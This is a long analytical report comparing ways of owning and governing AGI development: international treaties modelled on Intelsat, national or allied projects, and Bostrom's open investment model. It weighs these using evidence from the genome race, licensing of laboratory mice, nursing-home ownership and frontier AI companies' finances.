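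Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the US vote at 40% and took management away from COMSAT. Domestic and regional satellite systems and undersea cables later competed with Intelsat, and its members privatised it in 2001.

Intelsat shows that governments can own a commercially valuable technology together and put it to use quickly. It is weaker evidence that they can invent one together, because the US already had a clear technical lead and COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before the partners signed anything. The US also had unusual reasons to share. It wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and it needed foreign governments to build or allow ground stations. A country on the verge of AGI might need less consent from abroad,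 although MacAskill and Hadshar point out that the US relies on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses the comparison to draft a treaty. The nine founders would be the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four have essential parts of the chip industry. The draft leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later. Members would need permission to train frontier models on their own. The consortium would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt.

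The US would own 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that accept the limits on training, whether or not they join. Later members and private investors could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries could vote. A simple majority would settle ordinary questions, so the US could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine.

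These numbers limit the US less than they seem to. If every share carried a vote, the US would need almost 15 more percentage points for a major decision, about as much as all the other founders hold. But if companies bought the whole 23% and the consortium counted only voting shares, the US would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is more than two-thirds. It would then need only the agreement of five other founders.

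The draft therefore adds physical safeguards in case the US tries to seize the project once it has AGI. Half of the data centres would be outside the US, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the centres down. If the technology allows, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and unlocking them would take at least six founders. Countries outside the consortium that respected the training limits would get cheap, restricted access to the models and a promise that members wouldn't use AI against their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

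One commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that a multilateral project could hardly stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone might rule out such a project. Splitting the weights would make a finished model harder to steal, but it would do much less to stop engineers from taking their knowledge home.

### A national project

A single government could avoid most of this bargaining. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In an AI version, taxpayers would pay, the president and security agencies would be in charge, and the government would decide who could use the results.

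The history offers little evidence that public ownership brings public control. Belfield writes that the US government hid the Manhattan Project's funding from the cabinet, the vice president and Congress. Bostrom adds that a handful of congressional leaders knew the project existed but little more, and that Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt's death. Britain and Canada handed over research and scientists, and after the war the US denied them the bomb.

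A government can also restrain a company in ways that no domestic body can restrain a government. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* suggests that other countries might have to preserve the balance of power by threatening war or withholding chip-making equipment until the leading country shared its model. Relying on such pressure in place of a regulator would be dangerous.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue against a race between the US and China to build superintelligence. The US might lose, the race might cause a war because each side would fear a sudden shift in military power, or both sides might cut safety work and lose control of the AI. Rendall et al. don't think China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence, so an American crash programme meant to beat China could prompt it to start.

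### An allied partnership

Belfield proposes a partnership between the US, its allies and AI companies. Likely members include Britain, the Netherlands or France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. Allies would share the cost and contribute chips, energy and talent. Companies would do much of the work and could still profit from it. He considers this arrangement more realistic than nationalisation. Buying the companies at market value would cost trillions, and seizing them would lead to a long legal and political fight.

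The partners would first agree on a pilot and order the next generation of chips in advance. They would then train one frontier model and expand only if that went well. Later, chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps to nobody else for a time, so private developers would have to join or settle for smaller models. Finally, the partnership could open some of its records to rivals such as China, to reassure them that it was not training models in secret.

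US security agencies would guard the data centres, which would all be in the United States. Users in member countries could access the model through a central interface. Alternatively, the partnership could send the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, much as an enrichment plant sends uranium fuel to power stations under inspection.

Belfield ranks this allied project against private companies and a purely national project on seven criteria. He puts it first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile rivalry and resistance to misuse, second on security, and last on feasibility. Private companies come first on feasibility and last on legitimacy, security and safety. A national project comes first only on security.

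These rankings are one researcher's judgments, and some of them depend on how much influence the allies would have. Belfield expects the US to make the decisions, while the other members are consulted and can leave if they object. A threat to leave would be serious from a country that makes essential chip equipment but weak from one that contributes only money. The allied project deserves its high marks for safety and resistance to misuse only if enough members could make a serious threat.

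### Is one project safer than several?

Most of these plans would replace several competing laboratories with one, at least among Western countries. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how that would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

A merger would end the race between Western companies, though regulation might also slow it. Competition has some safety benefits, since rivals inspect each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling Western compute could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for a pause. But China might pool its own resources in response, and politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it hard to stop halfway.

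Whether a single project would be more secure is uncertain for a similar reason. It would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would also be a far more tempting target. Forethought is more confident that a single project would make it easier for a small group inside the project or the government to seize control. The project would face no domestic competitor with the skill to notice abuses and a reason to expose them. It would also have no commercial need to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI.

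Forethought's best guess is that centralising AGI development is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power, though Forethought is very uncertain about this. The view depends partly on its estimate that the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals is below 10%, which it says is lower than many others would put it. Someone who puts it much higher has more reason to accept concentrated power in exchange for a slower race.

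They also suggest a compromise, in which a central project would only pre-train models and test their safety. Several companies would then adapt the models and compete to sell them. This would keep the most dangerous step under public control and still give customers a choice.

How a single project runs may matter more than whether it exists. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the US government should take over AGI development and asks how it could reduce the risks if it did. She drew on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, in which the interviewer has prepared topics but can follow up on the answers. Her seven recommendations are:

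1. Technical teams report to the leadership at set intervals, after each set increase in compute, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. Staff can object anonymously through a representative.
2. Any technical employee can halt a training run, but a longer halt needs approval from more senior people.
3. A civilian board of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, approves large training runs and the use of new models inside the project.
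4. One team audits the safety work, and another estimates the chance of a catastrophe.
5. A separate division tracks foreign progress and plans for crises such as stolen weights, threats of war or an attempted coup from within.
6. A research project develops ways to verify a treaty that limits AI, for example through controls built into chips.
7. A plan limits how much authority AI systems get over the project's own research, and how far they may speed it up.

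Hastings-Woodhouse's fifth recommendation is to keep the division that tracks foreign progress separate from the people building AGI, who have a reason to exaggerate what China is doing. The recommendation draws partly on the Manhattan Project, where some scientists later believed that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven them to take too many risks.

Before each major stage, the technical teams would have to give the board a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that going ahead is safe enough. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a complete one for models far more advanced than those of 2025. A project that followed her rules would therefore probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time.

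A company could adopt much of this list immediately, but it lacks a board empowered by Congress and any assurance that domestic rivals would observe the same limits. A government monopoly could provide both, though it would still have foreign rivals. The interviews are a good source of ideas for safeguards, but they can't show that a government would obey its own board when it believed it was losing a race.

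### The case for selling shares to the world

Bostrom's open global investment model is the most developed argument for leaving AGI with companies. One or more corporations would build it, people and governments everywhere could buy their shares, and the host government would set safety rules. Bostrom believes today's arrangement is already fairly close to this model. He wants to improve it, and especially to prevent a nationalisation that would move away from it.

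In Bostrom's fullest example, a single American company sells shares to private investors, pension funds and foreign states. Even rivals of the US could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% per country. Charities that aim to benefit humanity would ideally own a significant part. The government could subsidise the company, help it absorb competitors and restrict competitors' access to chips, or it could let several companies compete. Bostrom doesn't choose between these versions. Competition is better if AGI resembles other technologies, but a single developer is better if someone must be able to stop development at a critical moment.

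The host government could block a dangerous product or halt development. It would promise not to seize the company, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell. To make the promise believable, the company could put data centres in several countries and give foreign governments digital keys. The American data centres would run only while enough of those governments kept sending approval. No single country could stop them, but two-thirds of the countries together might.

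Bostrom compares AGI companies with defence contractors. Lockheed Martin and Boeing have private shareholders, but the US government controls them closely as their main customer, through security clearances, inspectors in their factories and the power to put its own orders first. AGI companies would be easier political targets because they may earn enormous profits while employing few people, and the public may blame them for lost jobs. But shareholders worldwide, including powerful ones, would have a reason to defend them.

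Bostrom's best argument is practical. Company law already exists, investors would supply the money and the present AI companies would mostly cooperate. A treaty organisation could take years to negotiate, and AGI may be built before then. If governments later agree on common rules, they can apply them to the company. Bostrom claims only that some foreign shareholders might pursue their own AGI programmes less urgently, not that they would give them up.

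The plan's safeguards against expropriation are less practical. A US government that considered AGI vital to national security would be unlikely to let foreign states switch off American data centres. Without that safeguard, foreign investors would depend largely on promises that a later president could break.

### Is the share model fairer?

Bostrom also claims that his model would spread ownership more equally than an American public project. He measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. If a fraction *p* of people share everything equally and the rest have nothing, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so a project they all owned equally would score 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96.

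Nobody has precisely measured the figure for global share ownership. The figure for wealth of all kinds is about 0.89. Shares are more concentrated than other wealth (in the US, the richest 1% own 54% of public shares but about 35% of total wealth), so Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for shares. By this measure, share ownership is somewhat more equal than American public ownership. He adds that assuming all Americans have equal influence makes the public project look more equal than it would be.

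Which project looks more equal depends heavily on the measure. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's people, so if they all owned the project equally, no 1% of the world's people could hold more than about 24% of it (1 ÷ 4.2). The richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth, and probably a larger fraction of its stocks, so the American project looks more equal by the top 1%'s share. Bostrom's model does better on the Gini coefficient, which gives weight to the many moderately wealthy shareholders outside the US.

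The comparison also covers only public projects owned by a single country. By the same formula, a project owned equally by countries with a tenth of the world's population would score 0.90, as good as the best estimate for shares. Wider membership would lower the score further. Bostrom's calculation is therefore an argument against ownership by one country, and a much weaker one against public ownership in general.

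Shares in an AGI company may also be more concentrated than shares in general, because founders and early investors start with so many. Votes can be divided differently from profits. In Bostrom's example, three classes of shares carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If these classes made up 90%, 9% and 1% of all shares, holders of the 1,000-vote shares would receive 1% of the profits and cast about 85% of the votes. Bostrom uses the vote numbers only as an illustration and would like both profits and votes to be widely spread, but founders who want to keep control would have good reason to choose a similar structure.

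Neither arrangement directly provides much to people who own no shares and live outside the US. They would gain more from low prices, access to the technology and taxes on its profits. Bostrom counts taxes and competition in favour of his model. A public project could also share its benefits abroad, but for his figure of 0.96 he assumes that it would share nothing.

### Objections and replies

When Bostrom opened the paper to online discussion, one reader objected that the plan would reward the people who had created the danger. This reader had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic's first funding round, at a valuation of $1 billion, to avoid adding to the risk. Bostrom replied that society should hesitate to confiscate what people earned under the existing rules. He said governments could still tax extreme gains more heavily, for example by adding 10 percentage points to the rate on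 incomes above $1 trillion, but that a tax close to 100% would amount to confiscation and the model would no longer work.

Another worry was that insiders would divert the company's wealth to themselves. Bostrom answered that officials, university heads and charity executives abuse their positions too, so a critic needs some reason to think companies are worse. The theory of nonprofits offers one, since a charity's managers can't legally pay themselves its surplus, as a company's owners can. The theory applies less to officials, who are usually tempted by power.

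A sharper criticism was that Bostrom's defence of his model was inconsistent. He recommended it as cheap for governments and welcome to the companies, but answered concerns about its dangers by saying that governments could regulate as strictly as they liked. Strict rules might be neither cheap nor welcome. He replied that governments could spend money but would not have to, and that companies would object less to government investment than to a project that shut them down, nationalised them or outcompeted them. He also described a double veto, in which a dangerous step would need the consent of both the company and the government, while a national project would need only the government's. The second veto is an advantage only if the company and the government have different interests, so it would not help if both wanted to win the same race.

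Another reader rejected the premise, arguing that the only safe choice for the foreseeable future is not to build AGI at all, and that people who understand the danger should unite to shut down frontier development. None of the ownership plans addresses this objection by itself. The Intelsat-style treaty comes closest because it would prohibit frontier training outside the consortium, but it would still have the consortium eventually build superintelligence.

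### What company leaders say

The heads of the leading companies have defended private control only with reservations. In late February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon while Anthropic was in an open dispute with it. Sam Altman then took questions on X. According to Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026), he conceded that OpenAI had rushed the deal, but said he had wanted to calm a conflict that could hurt the whole industry, partly because it might lead the government to nationalise a laboratory.

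Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that Altman also called the government's treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent" and promised not to carry out mass surveillance even if it became legal. His deference therefore had a limit, which he reserved the right to set. The director of a laboratory in a national project would have far less freedom to refuse.

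Altman has been more open to public money for infrastructure. The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* quotes him as saying that taxpayers shouldn't rescue companies that make bad decisions, and that if OpenAI fails, others will carry on. Public ownership of data centres would give a government some influence over AI, but whoever rents the machines would still design the models.

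In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was uncomfortable with private companies building AI, though he preferred joint governance to control by the government alone, according to *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (Bolt, 2026). His position is close to Bostrom's double veto. Two months later, Anthropic sold shares to the public, which also brought its ownership closer to Bostrom's model.

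## What happened in other fields: genomes, laboratory mice and nursing homes

Nobody has built a frontier model under most of these designs, so nobody can compare their results with the companies'. Evidence from other fields is a partial substitute. Sometimes a public body and a company do the same work at the same time, or the terms of access change suddenly for some researchers but not others. Economists call such cases natural experiments, because events divide people or projects into groups that a researcher can compare. The human genome and a dispute over laboratory mice provide tests of Arrow's argument that selling knowledge shuts out people who could have used it. Nursing homes provide a test of the prediction that profit-seeking owners will cut quality that buyers can't see.

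### Two projects, one genome

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a public effort to sequence the human genome, which means reading the order of the chemical building blocks in a person's DNA. It was due to finish in 2005. In May 1998 a new company, Celera, led by the scientist Craig Venter, set out to sequence the whole genome in three years.

The two projects had nearly opposite rules on access. From 1996, laboratories in the public project had to post their data on an open website within 24 hours of sequencing. Celera released its draft in February 2001, but people had to agree not to redistribute it or use it commercially before they could see it. Academics could use it free for non-commercial research. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for fuller access, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Anyone who wanted to sell a product based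 on the data had to negotiate a licence.

These customers knew that the public project would sequence the same genes by 2003 and release the data for free, but they paid because they didn't want to wait. AI companies sell a similar head start over free open-weight models.

Celera's terms applied to any given gene for two years at most. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, used this short period to measure how the terms affected later work. She followed 27,882 genes, of which Celera had been the first to sequence 1,682. For each one, she counted the scientific papers about its links to traits and diseases, and checked whether any laboratory offered a diagnostic test that used it. Her simplest comparison sets Celera's genes against others that became available in the same year:

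| | Celera genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of genes | 1,682 | 2,851 |
| Papers per gene, 2001–2009 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| At least a tentative link to a trait or disease by 2009 | 40% | 56% |
| Used in a diagnostic test by 2009 | 3.0% | 5.4% |

This comparison is unfair to Celera. Part of the public project had targeted genes of known medical importance, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes were less promising on average. When Williams adjusted for how many papers had discussed each gene before 2001, the gap in later papers shrank from 0.88 per gene to 0.33. More than half of the apparent loss therefore reflected which genes Celera had rather than what it did with them. The gap in diagnostic tests shrank proportionally less, from 2.3 percentage points to 1.4.

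Williams then compared each gene before and after the public project released it. While Celera's terms applied, a gene had 0.11 fewer papers published about it each year, a drop equal to 45% of the average for all genes. The gene was also 8.3 percentage points less likely to have a known link to a trait or disease.

Her last test used only Celera's genes. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier scientific interest in a gene didn't predict the year it was re-sequenced. Scientists were soon publishing on both groups at about the same rate, but they still knew less about the genes that had spent an extra year under Celera's terms. This gap lasted until the data ended in 2009, though it was statistically significant in only some of those years. The pattern is consistent with an extra year of restriction putting research on a gene permanently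 a year behind.

Overall, Williams puts the loss in later research and products at 20% to 30%. Some of this may be displacement, because scientists who avoided Celera's genes could have worked on others instead. The total loss would then be smaller.

Celera's terms were generous to academics but still did harm. Williams found some academics unsure what the terms allowed, including one who didn't know whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. Companies usually negotiated a licence after they had paid for the research, when Celera could demand more. They also had to explain their idea to Celera, which was developing gene products itself and might copy it. A start-up that builds on an AI company's model runs similar risks, because its supplier can change the terms later or launch a competing product.

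### Why gene patents did less harm

Celera's restrictions came from contracts. It also applied for patents on its genes, but the patent office turned down most of the applications. Many people assumed that gene patents would hold back research in the same way, and Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams tested this in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019). They compared genes in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications. They also used the fact that some examiners are stricter than others, so whether a gene is patented depends partly on who happens to handle the application. Both methods showed that gene patents had no important effect, on average, on later research or products.

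The two results are compatible because the restrictions applied at different stages. A patent application has to describe the invention, so other scientists can read the sequence whether or not the patent is granted. The owner can then object to certain uses, but many owners leave academics alone. Celera's contract applied earlier, because everyone had to accept its terms before seeing the data. Consistent with this, Williams cites surveys finding that biomedical researchers tend to change what they work on when they can't get materials, data or software.

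A company that keeps its model's weights private is more like Celera than a patent holder, though it is stricter than Celera because outsiders can't inspect the weights on any terms. The Celera result is therefore the better guide to AI. It suggests that weaker patents would do little for outside researchers if companies kept their models private.

### What Celera did for speed

Williams measured the harm from Celera's terms once it had entered the race, but she did not try to measure what its entry had contributed. After Celera appeared, the public project moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003 and promised a rough draft before that. Many observers credit the competition for these changes.

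Celera's terms covered 1,047 genes for about one year and 635 for about two, or about 2,300 gene-years in total. Even if research on those genes had stopped completely in that time, which is far worse than what Williams found, Celera would have made up for it by bringing the whole genome forward by one month, because a month's gain on 27,882 genes is also about 2,300 gene-years. This rough calculation treats all genes as equally valuable, and nobody knows how slow the public project would have been on its own. But if Celera deserves credit for even a small part of the two years, it probably did more good than harm.

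Celera's speed is a point in favor of companies, but the public gained from it because a public project of similar ability responded and released everything soon afterwards. AI has no such project at the frontier, where entry costs billions of dollars. The companies that publish their models' weights come closest to doing this, but they can stop whenever they like.

The race also led the public project, which had been aiming for a near-perfect sequence, to release a rougher draft first so that most of the genome would be in the public domain as soon as possible. A non-commercial body thus lowered the quality of its first release because it had a rival, much as the race model predicts for any team that minds losing. This did little harm because errors in the draft could be corrected, and the project finished the sequence in 2003. A public AI laboratory under the same pressure might spend less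 time on safety tests, and some of the resulting mistakes might be impossible to correct.

Williams suggests that if Celera's entry was valuable but its terms were harmful, a government could have paid the company a lump sum and put the genes it had sequenced in the public domain. A government could make AI companies a similar offer for older models. The price would be enormous for the newest models, and the government would first have to be sure that releasing the weights was safe. The public genome project could post a gene within a day because hardly anyone could do damage with it.

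### Opening up laboratory mice

In the 1980s, biologists learned to engineer mice with particular genetic changes for studying human diseases. Knock-out mice lack a chosen gene. Oncomice carry an added gene that makes them prone to cancer. In Cre-lox mice, researchers can switch off a gene in one tissue and leave it working elsewhere.

All these techniques were patented, but the patent holders behaved very differently. The University of Utah never enforced its patent on knock-out mice, and the Jackson Laboratory, a nonprofit in Maine, supplied the mice at roughly cost. DuPont, the chemical company, controlled the patents on oncomice and Cre-lox mice. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2008) describes its terms. Scientists who took a licence had to report their progress to DuPont every year and accept limits on sharing mice with colleagues. DuPont also claimed a share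 of the revenue from any resulting product. Engineering a new mouse took at least 18 months and could still infringe DuPont's patents.

Scientists protested for years, and some broke the terms by sharing mice. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, reached agreements with DuPont on Cre-lox mice in 1998 and oncomice in 1999. After that, academics only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). DuPont kept its rights over commercial uses as part of the deal, according to NIH's *OncoMouse® Agreement*.

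Murray and her co-authors measured the effect by counting citations. Whoever creates a new mouse publishes an article about it, and scientists who later use the mouse cite that article. The team compared citations before and after the agreements, and used knock-out mice and naturally mutated mice, whose terms hadn't changed, to estimate what would have happened without them.

Aghion (2016), in *Économie de la science*, gives results for 2,171 of these articles. The agreements affected 130 of them, and yearly citations to those 130 rose by 30% compared with the others. The increase was 22% in the first three years and 43% in the next three, so it wasn't just a burst of delayed projects. In the 2008 draft, which used a somewhat different sample, the increase was 21%.

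Most of the growth came from newcomers. Citations by senior authors who had never cited a given mouse before rose by 38%, while the change among those who had was too small to distinguish from chance. The number of papers that introduced new keywords, a rough sign of new topics, rose by 26%, while the number without them didn't increase. A plausible reason, given in the American Economic Association's account, is that a laboratory that already has the mice can carry on with its usual work, but one with an untested idea won't pay a high price for an experiment that may fail.

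Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) reported in the final version of their paper that scientists had not created fewer new engineered mice after access became easier. Economists might have expected a decline, since easier access leaves inventors with less to sell. The finding is reassuring about the people who use such tools, but it is weaker evidence about the companies that invent them. DuPont had developed Cre-lox long before the agreements, when it could still hope to charge for it. Nobody knows whether DuPont would have developed it if it had expected to give academics nearly free access.

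The evidence on Cre-lox mice is also thin. It rests on only 28 articles in Aghion's sample, and the estimated increase in citations to those articles was 18% in the 2008 draft but 47% in his figures. The finding that access brings in new people is better supported than the estimated size of any one effect.

DuPont remained a company throughout, and the gains came from a change in its terms for academics, not from a new owner or a public competitor. For AI, this supports plans such as Konwinski's research commons, and any arrangement that gives outside scientists cheap and dependable access to company models. Such access matters most for safety research, where nobody knows in advance which unusual idea will help researchers find a flaw.

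The mouse agreements were closer to supervised access to a model through an interface than to the release of open weights, because scientists got their mice from a known supplier under a licence, and a mouse is much harder to copy than a file. Supervised access is also less dangerous than open weights, but it would have to include computing time. Mice were cheap once a biologist had permission to use them, but permission to study a frontier model is worth little to a university that can't afford to run the experiments.

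Another difference is that AI models go out of date quickly. The benefits of opening access to the mice were still growing after four to six years, by which time an AI model would be obsolete. Two years of restricted access, as with Celera's genes, would span several generations of models. Researchers who received each model only after its successor had appeared would always be studying the problems of an older model.

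### Who owns the nursing home

The genome and laboratory mouse cases show how limited access affects research, but they provide almost no evidence on whether owners take care. Nursing homes, one of Hansmann's original examples, are better evidence on that.

Private equity firms raise money from investors, buy businesses, and usually aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. They owned less than 1% of America's skilled nursing facilities in 2005 and 9% in 2015, according to NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021). *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) used records from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, to study what happened to the patients.

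A simple comparison of death rates would mislead for two reasons. Private equity firms may choose to buy homes that were already better or worse than average. The homes they own also tend to admit healthier patients, which lowers their death rates regardless of the quality of care.

Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) explain how they dealt with both problems in *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, an earlier draft of the study. They measured how each home changed after its sale and compared that with the change at other homes over the same period. To deal with the choice of patients, they used the distance between patients and homes. People often go to a home near where they live, and living near one owned by a private equity firm shouldn't in itself affect anyone's health. Some patients therefore end up in these homes for reasons unrelated to their health, and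 the researchers could use them to estimate the effect of ownership.

A study of nursing homes found that private equity ownership increased deaths during patients' stays and the following 90 days by 11%. If 150 of every 1,000 patients would have died in that period anyway, this would mean 16 or 17 more deaths. Homes also employed fewer nurses and complied less well with care standards after they were sold, which helps to explain the result. The 2021 version of the study, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, put the increase at 10% and estimated on that basis that private equity ownership had caused 20,150 additional deaths over twelve years.

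This is strong evidence that owners can cut quality in ways that kill people, even when customers are free to go elsewhere. It isn't evidence that charities are safer than companies, because the study compares private equity with other for-profit ownership, as Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021) points out. About 70% of nursing homes are run for profit, according to Quartz's *Nursing homes owned by private equity have higher death rates*, and their margins are only 1% to 2% a year. Constantine Yannelis, one of the economists who did the study, told Quartz that "the incentive structure is misaligned", especially when owners focus on short-term results. On this reading, the danger depends on how hard the owners press for profit and how soon they want it. Gupta and colleagues describe the effects as nuanced, with harm to some groups of patients.

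For AI, the result suggests considering what a laboratory's investors expect, not only its legal form. A company whose investors can wait ten years for a return has less reason to skimp on testing than one whose investors want their money back in three. Reports about Safe Superintelligence's investors suggest that even a laboratory that sells nothing can face this pressure.

The study also bears on whether outside rules will keep companies careful, as they seem to do in the drug industry. Nursing homes must also meet written standards, but compliance got worse after private equity firms took over. A drug company must prove its product safe before selling it, while a nursing home stays open between inspections. If that difference explains why rules seem to work better in the drug industry, AI laboratories would need approval before each major release, because occasional checks afterwards wouldn't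 be enough.

Other parts of the comparison favour the companies. Nursing care changes slowly, and a new owner can save more by cutting staff than by inventing anything. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model favours private ownership least under these conditions. Invention matters far more in AI, and the nursing home figures can't show whether the gains from invention would outweigh the harm from cost-cutting.

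Harm is also easier to measure in nursing homes than in frontier AI. Deaths in nursing homes are frequent enough to count, and they happen at thousands of separate homes, only some of which changed owners. Even so, the researchers needed records from 2000 to 2017 to detect the effect. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and their models change every few months. If commercial pressure made a rare disaster 11% more likely, no comparison of this kind would reveal it in time.

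## What frontier AI costs and who has paid for it

The public has been able to read a frontier AI developer's accounts since October 2026, when Anthropic published the registration statement that an American company must file before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic amended the statement on November 2. The accounts help to test a claim behind much of the case for having companies that sell products build AGI, that only a developer with something to sell can pay for it. If the claim is right, the costs should be more than governments and donors could afford, and customers should have paid most of them so far.

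### From one training run to a year's bill

Estimates of a frontier model's cost differ widely, largely because people count different things. The smallest figures cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. Belfield lists estimates of $50,000 for OpenAI's GPT-2, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4. Epoch AI, the research group that made those estimates, puts Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at $490 million. The run took about 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which rent for roughly $2 an hour each. The number of hours is uncertain because xAI's public statements were vague.

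According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training costs are growing by a factor of 3.5 a year. At that rate, a model like Grok 4 would have cost about $1.7 billion a year later. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on whether countries can build their own frontier AI, gives lower figures of hundreds of millions of dollars for 2026 models and $1 billion to $3 billion for late-2027 models. On either estimate, the forecast of billion-dollar training runs by 2027 in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) looks sound.

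The final training run is a small part of the work, though. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about a tenth of that went to the final runs of released models (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that OpenAI never released. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took 23% and 12% of research compute. A public laboratory that budgeted for one big training run would therefore leave out most of its research costs.

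Answering users' requests, called inference, can cost as much as research and training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research, including training. OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending and about a hundred times the cost of Grok 4's final training run.

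### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that at most 27% of this served paying customers, about 7% provided free access, and at least 66% went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. The last two figures are estimates because Anthropic doesn't publish the full breakdown. Its compute bill reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

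Anthropic's revenue grew faster than its spending on compute. In the first half of 2025, customers paid it $1.16 billion, half of what it spent on compute. In the first half of 2026, they paid $16.3 billion, almost twice what it spent on compute. For the first nine months of 2026, revenue was $33.2 billion and the operating loss was $1.26 billion, so customers covered 96% of operating costs. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that the company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. Most of the revenue came from businesses and developers that pay according to use, and about a quarter came from the five largest customers.

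The same accounts show a net loss of $104 billion for those nine months, mainly because investors came to value Anthropic more highly. Of that loss, $94.3 billion came from changes in the value of financing agreements, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Most of these were convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. For example, an investor might lend a company $100 million with the right to swap the loan for shares worth $100 million at the time. If the share price triples, those shares are worth $300 million, and the company has to record the extra $200 million as a loss, even though no cash leaves the company.

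By June 30, 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to figures Zvi Mowshowitz quotes from its registration statement. In five years it had therefore spent only about $9.4 billion more than it took in from customers.

Anthropic's future bills are far larger. Its amended statement lists about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $70 billion falls due within twelve months, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. Most of the large contracts run for years, and Anthropic can't freely cancel them. It owes Google and Amazon minimum payments however little it uses. The main exception is a deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, which either side can cancel from early 2027 with 90 days' notice.

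Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after an initial public offering at $83 a share. The offering and a planned $26 billion private sale to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia total more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). About $2 billion of that went to founders selling some of their own shares. The price valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion, more than 40 times its revenue over the previous year. Buyers were paying mostly for future revenue, and they got little control because the founders keep a majority of ordinary votes.

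### OpenAI's wider gap

OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public, so its figures come from documents that journalists have obtained. Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* reports 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Research and development cost $19.18 billion, more than the company's revenue.

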